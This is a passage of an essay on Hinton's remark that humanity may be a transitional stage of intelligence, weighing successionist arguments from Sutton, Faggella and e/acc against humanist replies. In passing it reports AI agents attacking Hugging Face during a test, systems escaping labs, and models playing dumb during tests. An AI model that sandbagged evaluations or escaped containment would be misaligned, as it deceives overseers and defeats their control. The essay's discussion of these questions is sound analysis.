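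He does not seem to have changed his forecast as much. In 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview from 6 October 2026, he repeats that AI will not really stop, because it is too valuable to science, medicine and education and too much money depends on it. Someone can consistently sign a petition they expect to fail, since it can still make a smaller measure easier to pass and signing takes almost no effort.

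Most of Hinton's effort in 2026 went into smaller measures. In September he took part in a closed briefing for US senators and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act. He favours a system like the one for medicines, in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it and independent evaluators check the evidence. According to 虎嗅网, the briefing left him slightly more hopeful, though he noted that the senators who came were already concerned. Ma reports that Hinton thinks regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. The comparison understates his proposal, since a regulator that can refuse approval can stop a particular model.

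Approval before sale would also come too late for some of the dangers Hinton describes. The agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and a system can escape from a laboratory that never meant to sell it. An open letter that Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed in October 2026 addresses this problem more directly. As Constantin explains, they asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures. That would be a modest version of the cooperation Hinton had hoped for at EmTech, but it would work only if the governments whose companies build the models agreed to it.

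### Does saying AI cannot be stopped help to make it so?

A company that would stop if its rivals did has to guess what they will do. If one of the most respected people in the field announces that nobody will stop, each company has more reason to carry on, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Scientists have sometimes managed to pause their research. In 1974, biologists suspended certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. They would not have tried this if they had all believed that a pause was naive.

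Hinton's best reply is that he was describing incentives, which people can change once they see them clearly. He puts more weight on regulation than on a voluntary pause because a law or treaty binds every company at once, so none has to trust its competitors to stop. A false promise of a halt would also do harm if people put off safety research because they expected more time. And the biologists who paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 were a small community with little money at stake, whereas AI companies had spent billions before Hinton said anything.

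Hinton also doesn't argue, as some supporters of AI successors do, that we should welcome AI because it is unstoppable. A TechRadar headline has him suggesting that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing" AI.

Still, the objection counts against Hinton's 2023 wording. The words "inevitable" and "naive" left no room for a change in incentives, and attitudes have since shifted. Ma reports that by September 2026, OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Anthropic's call to slow the development of the most advanced models. Hinton said this was better than nothing but not good enough. Companies that call for a slowdown may not carry one out, and the pressures he described in 2023 remain. But the forecast that nobody will stop is weaker now that some of the leading developers are asking for help to slow down.

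## Whether replacement would be good, and how each side uses the remark

When Hinton calls for safety research, he assumes that replacement would be bad, but some people who share much of his forecast would welcome it.

Hinton gave his own view most directly in an interview with Guyon Espiner of the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ. *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025), published on 28 May, quotes his "greatest fear", that digital beings turn out to be "a better form of intelligence than people". He thought this would be "a bad thing for people", because "we'd no longer be needed". He presumably meant better at learning and reasoning, since it would be odd to fear morally better beings.

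The words "for people" matter, because something can be bad for people without being bad overall. Some would call the worry self-centred, and Hinton more or less accepts this. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article about his Guardian interview that October, he said he was willing to be a little selfish and choose humans.

His reason, that people would no longer be needed, is weaker than his verdict. He told Espiner that anyone who wonders what life is like below the top intelligence should "ask a chicken". But people do need, or at least want, chickens. They keep more than 20 billion alive at any time for meat and eggs, and most of them live badly. How people fared under AI would depend more on whether it cared about them than on whether it needed them, and Hinton's maternal proposal is meant to secure that care.

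### The case for welcoming successors

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good. Some philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists hold an older wish, for humans to disappear and leave nothing like them behind. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical essay, calls both views "pro-extinctionist", but only successionists want something to take humanity's place.

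Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is the most eminent of them. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from 2025, got him to lay out his argument that succession is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no single government or agreed view about how to run the world.
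2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's first step resembles Hinton's fatalism about AI development, and his fourth resembles Hinton's doubt that less intelligent beings can stay in charge. Sutton is more certain than Hinton, who has never called replacement inevitable. He also allows for a wider range of outcomes, since the successors he describes could be "augmented humans" as well as machines. His four steps, like Hinton's premises, support only the conclusion that humans will lose control.

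Hinton and Sutton disagree much more about how to feel about replacement. Sutton encourages people "to think positively about it". He told Patel that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that AI would be the success of that effort. He thinks that, from the point of view of the universe, the transition is as large as the formation of stars or the beginning of life. He contrasts plants, animals and people, which reproduce without understanding how they work, with designed minds, which would understand intelligence well enough to design others. This description doesn't fit current neural networks very well, since engineers write the training procedure but cannot fully explain what the resulting weights do.

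Sutton also said we could choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements. Patel replied that kinship is little reason to welcome successors, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel said that a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of revolution would follow.

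Sutton accepted that succession could turn out well or badly, and said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is an important concession, because most people have not agreed to succession and probably would not, and if it will happen regardless of what they want, it isn't voluntary.

Sutton has held these views for some time. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion at which he argued that giving advanced AI autonomy might be desirable and even necessary. In a keynote speech in Shanghai in September 2025, he repeated the four steps and said that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's report, *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

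Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm called Emerj, is more selective about successors. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his opinion that humanity would most likely "fade out" soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Faggella doubts that people will have much control over this, but he hopes to arrange "a nice way of bowing out". He wants a "worthy successor", which would have "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than humanity as a whole. If only some successors are worthy, it matters which systems people build, so Faggella has as much reason as Hinton to object to a careless race to build them.

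Faggella organised a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, which Sigal Samuel attended and described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella said most people there disagreed with Carson. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that human extinction would be all right because AI had learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on. But a library also preserves human text, and nobody would think it made up for the loss of everyone who could read.

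Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological progress. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter to him whether intelligence runs on cells or chips. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *where is this all heading*, the theory behind e/acc is that the laws of thermodynamics draw any advanced civilisation towards superhuman AI, so we can either speed up the creation of our successors or freeze technology and collapse. This leaves out any course between the two, such as developing most technology freely and the most dangerous kinds slowly.

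The same essay suggests that most e/acc supporters don't believe any of this and are mainly optimists who expect AI to serve people. That is a good reason to be cautious about attributing such beliefs to the movement's famous friends. Samuel notes that the investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Neither remark shows that the speaker wants humanity to end.

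Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015, when Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Public accounts of the exchange come mainly from Musk and other people who were there. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and philosophers usually raise the charge on behalf of animals. If AIs have interests, the charge gives us a reason to count them, but not to stop counting our own, just as opposing racism doesn't oblige a family to give up its home to a more talented one.

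### From "will" to "should"

In the lecture abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton writes that AI can be seen as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced" with courage and pride. But being inevitable doesn't make something worth embracing. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and that is no reason to look forward to it. Inevitability could be a reason to stop resisting an outcome and make the best of it, but people can do that even when they think the outcome is terrible.

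A better version of the argument starts from ability:

1. Digital intelligence will be more capable than people.
2. More capable beings are more valuable.
3. It is good for more valuable beings to take the place of less valuable ones.
4. So it would be good for digital intelligence to replace people.

Hinton accepts something close to the first premise. The second is usually left unstated, and in Faggella's definition it depends entirely on the word "subsequently", which makes moral value a consequence of capability and the power to survive. Few people apply this rule to one another. A surgeon may be more useful in an emergency than a retired bus driver, but the surgeon's life isn't worth more. The rule would also make a bacterium that can survive in boiling water better, in that respect, than a child.

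The third premise can be false even if the second is true. A more valuable being could exist alongside people, adding to the value in the world without anyone having to disappear.

Some successionists appeal to evolution to argue that replacement would be good. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticised this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He thinks they confuse evolution with progress, and notes that evolution gave people an appetite for sugar and fat that harms them where food is plentiful. He adds that evolution would be bad for AIs too, because it produces constant conflict and makes altruism hard to sustain. This should worry successionists in particular, since the AI that wins such a conflict might not be the wise and happy being that Faggella has in mind.

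Hendrycks also quotes Sutton as saying that superhuman AI will be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". If it were beyond good and bad, nobody could call its arrival good.

### If successors had richer lives

Successionists can drop the claim about capability and argue that experience is what matters. Faggella made this case at the symposium, suggesting that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. If AI could carry the flame further and have forms of happiness that people cannot imagine, he said, perhaps we should let it.

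Suppose eight billion people each have one unit of worthwhile experience, and a trillion digital minds could each have two. Replacing the people would raise the total from 8 billion units to 2 trillion, but keeping them as well would raise it slightly more, to 2.008 trillion. So if the total is all that matters, replacement is best only when the resources people use would support more than four billion extra digital minds, which they might if the machines were very efficient.

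Most people would still reject that conclusion, because it treats the people who die as containers for experience that can be replaced with better ones. Killing a couple so that a happier family can have their house is wrong even if total happiness goes up. The objection is weaker if nobody is killed and humanity gradually dies out because people choose to have fewer children. Humanity would still lose its future, but it's harder to say whom that would wrong.

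A commenter on the LessWrong post *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that anyone who says what makes a life valuable, whether happiness, understanding or love, has to accept that some other being might have more of it. Replacing humans could then turn out to be "objectively optimal". The commenter thinks many versions of successionism are obviously bad and wants great care before any irreversible change, but objects to ruling out every version in advance. This is the best argument for successionism. It shows that replacement could be good, though only under conditions that nobody knows how to check, and it gives no reason to favour the AI that companies are likely to build first.

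The usual reply is that successors might have no experience at all, so conscious experience could end with us. Hinton can't easily use this reply. "I believe they're already conscious," he said of current AI models on the Big Technology podcast in June 2026, and he thinks we will have to accept that non-biological things can be "other beings like us". He cites as evidence that models sometimes play dumb during tests or ask whether they are being tested. Researchers then write that the model was "aware" of the test, and he says that in ordinary speech being aware means being conscious.

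This evidence is weak. A system can detect a test without feeling anything, as a smoke alarm detects smoke, and "aware" can mean either detecting or feeling. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares believing that a language model is conscious to believing that a convincing deepfake is real. But Hinton believes that machines can be conscious, so he cannot consistently say that the machines replacing us would have no experience. He could still say that their experience would be poorer than ours, or miserable.

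Hinton seems to know that the subject is awkward for him. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI consciousness*, he says he seldom mentions it because it "puts people off from the other safety messages". He gave 凤凰网's readers a similar reason for his doubts about Anthropic's discussions with philosophers over moral concern for AI, saying that talk of duties to these beings loses the audience. That is advice about campaigning and doesn't address whether the duties exist.

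Hinton's remaining objection is loyalty to people, which can be a good reason. Parents who save their own child from a fire before a stranger's do not have to prove that their child is more valuable. In the Guardian interview, Hinton described AI as a third blow to human self-importance, after Copernicus and Darwin, so he can side with humans without believing that they are special. Sutton would reply that people should avoid "entitlement", the feeling that those who were here first should always have things their way. But he also told Patel that it is appropriate to work towards our own local goals and look after our families, and keeping one's family alive is clearly such a goal.

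Loyalty can justify refusing to make way for other beings, however, but not treating them however we like. In University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, Hinton hoped that AI systems could be kept benevolent and "caring much more about people than they care about themselves". If such systems are conscious, as he now believes, engineers would be making beings that put their makers' interests above their own. Hinton might say that a being designed to enjoy looking after people loses nothing by doing so. Many people would still be disturbed by a proposal to produce human servants this way.

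### The humanist replies

Samuel argues that no one can rank species by value from a neutral standpoint. When someone says a more valuable species should take our place, she asks, "more valuable to whom?" Value is always value to someone, she argues, and "we're valuable to us". This gives Hinton's loyalty a better foundation, because on her view there is no neutral standpoint from which it looks selfish. But AIs with interests would be valuable to themselves in the same sense, so they and humans would each have reason to prefer their own survival. Her argument therefore shows that people need not agree to their own extinction, but it would not persuade an AI to spare them.

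Samuel doesn't defend humanity exactly as it is. She points out that *Homo sapiens* has always changed. Farmed food reshaped our jaws, for example, and algorithms now direct our attention. She therefore thinks we need more than Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human," in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, to decide which changes to accept.

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) explains why older forms of humanism struggle with the prospect of replacement. They made human value and agency the foundation of philosophy, and a machine that does everything better seems to leave people with nothing. This is a problem only for someone who valued people for being the best at things. The same problem helps explain what the magazine calls "doomer accelerationism", whose followers keep developing AI even when they doubt that doing so will help anyone control it.

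In the interview *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, describes anti-humanism as "a symptom of some disease or malaise in society" that its supporters present as enlightenment. She says that people are busier, lonelier and less certain of the future, and have lost faith in one another. This is an incomplete argument against successionism, since a lonely person's belief may be true. It has more force against Sutton, who made disappointment with humanity part of his case. If institutions and local networks of care have broken down, as Vallor thinks, repairing them is a more obvious response than looking for a replacement species.

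The British philosopher John Gray has less faith in humanism than either of them, but he makes a good point about what successionists value. In *The human era is ending*, Gray (2023) observes that people who look forward to a superior species imagine it as more knowing and never as "more playful or funnier". He thinks they are picturing inflated versions of themselves. They are clever people who chose intelligence as the measure, and a comedian or a nurse might have chosen something else.

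### Who has quoted the remark

Gray is also one of the few commentators on this question known to quote Hinton's sentence from EmTech. There is little evidence that successionists use it. Sutton does not mention Hinton in his abstract or when he explains succession to Patel, and the remark does not appear in Sutner's account of Faggella. Sutton's and Faggella's views resemble part of Hinton's, but that does not show that they took anything from him or rely on his authority. Hendrycks's paper could not have cited the remark, because the paper came out in March 2023, two months before Hinton made it.

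Readers can check four versions besides the Computerworld headline and its reposts. They are Brown's article for MIT Sloan, the software company GlobalLogic's blog post *humans just an evolutionary step in planetary intelligence*, and the versions from Gray and 凤凰网.

| Date | Source | Version of the remark | The hedge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | MIT Sloan | "quite conceivable", introduced by "At worst" | Kept | Warning from an authority |
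| August 2023 | Gray | The full sentence | Kept | Warning from an authority, within an argument that nobody can halt AI |
| No date given | GlobalLogic | Humans are "just an isolated step" | Lost, though Hinton "fears" it | Warning that the writer finds "completely reasonable" |
| October 2026 | 凤凰网 | Humanity is "very likely" a transitional stage (translated) | Hardened | Warning, in the article's summary line |

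The Chinese wording may be an accident of translation. 很有可能 usually means "very likely", but a translator could easily choose it for "quite conceivable", and a Chinese reader would then mistake a statement of possibility for a forecast.

Gray comes closest to using the remark to argue for inevitability. He quotes it just after saying that there is "no chance of any pause", and then writes that humankind cannot remove the threat. But his reasons are commercial competition and rivalry between states, and he uses Hinton's sentence only to show that an expert is worried. He also doesn't conclude that machines will replace us. He thinks AI systems might destroy one another in a war and leave human survivors behind, and he calls the idea that evolution tends towards a single godlike intelligence "a relic of monotheism".

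All four treat the remark as a warning, including the two that dropped Hinton's hedge or replaced it with firmer wording. None uses it to argue that replacement would be good or cites it as an example of defeatism.
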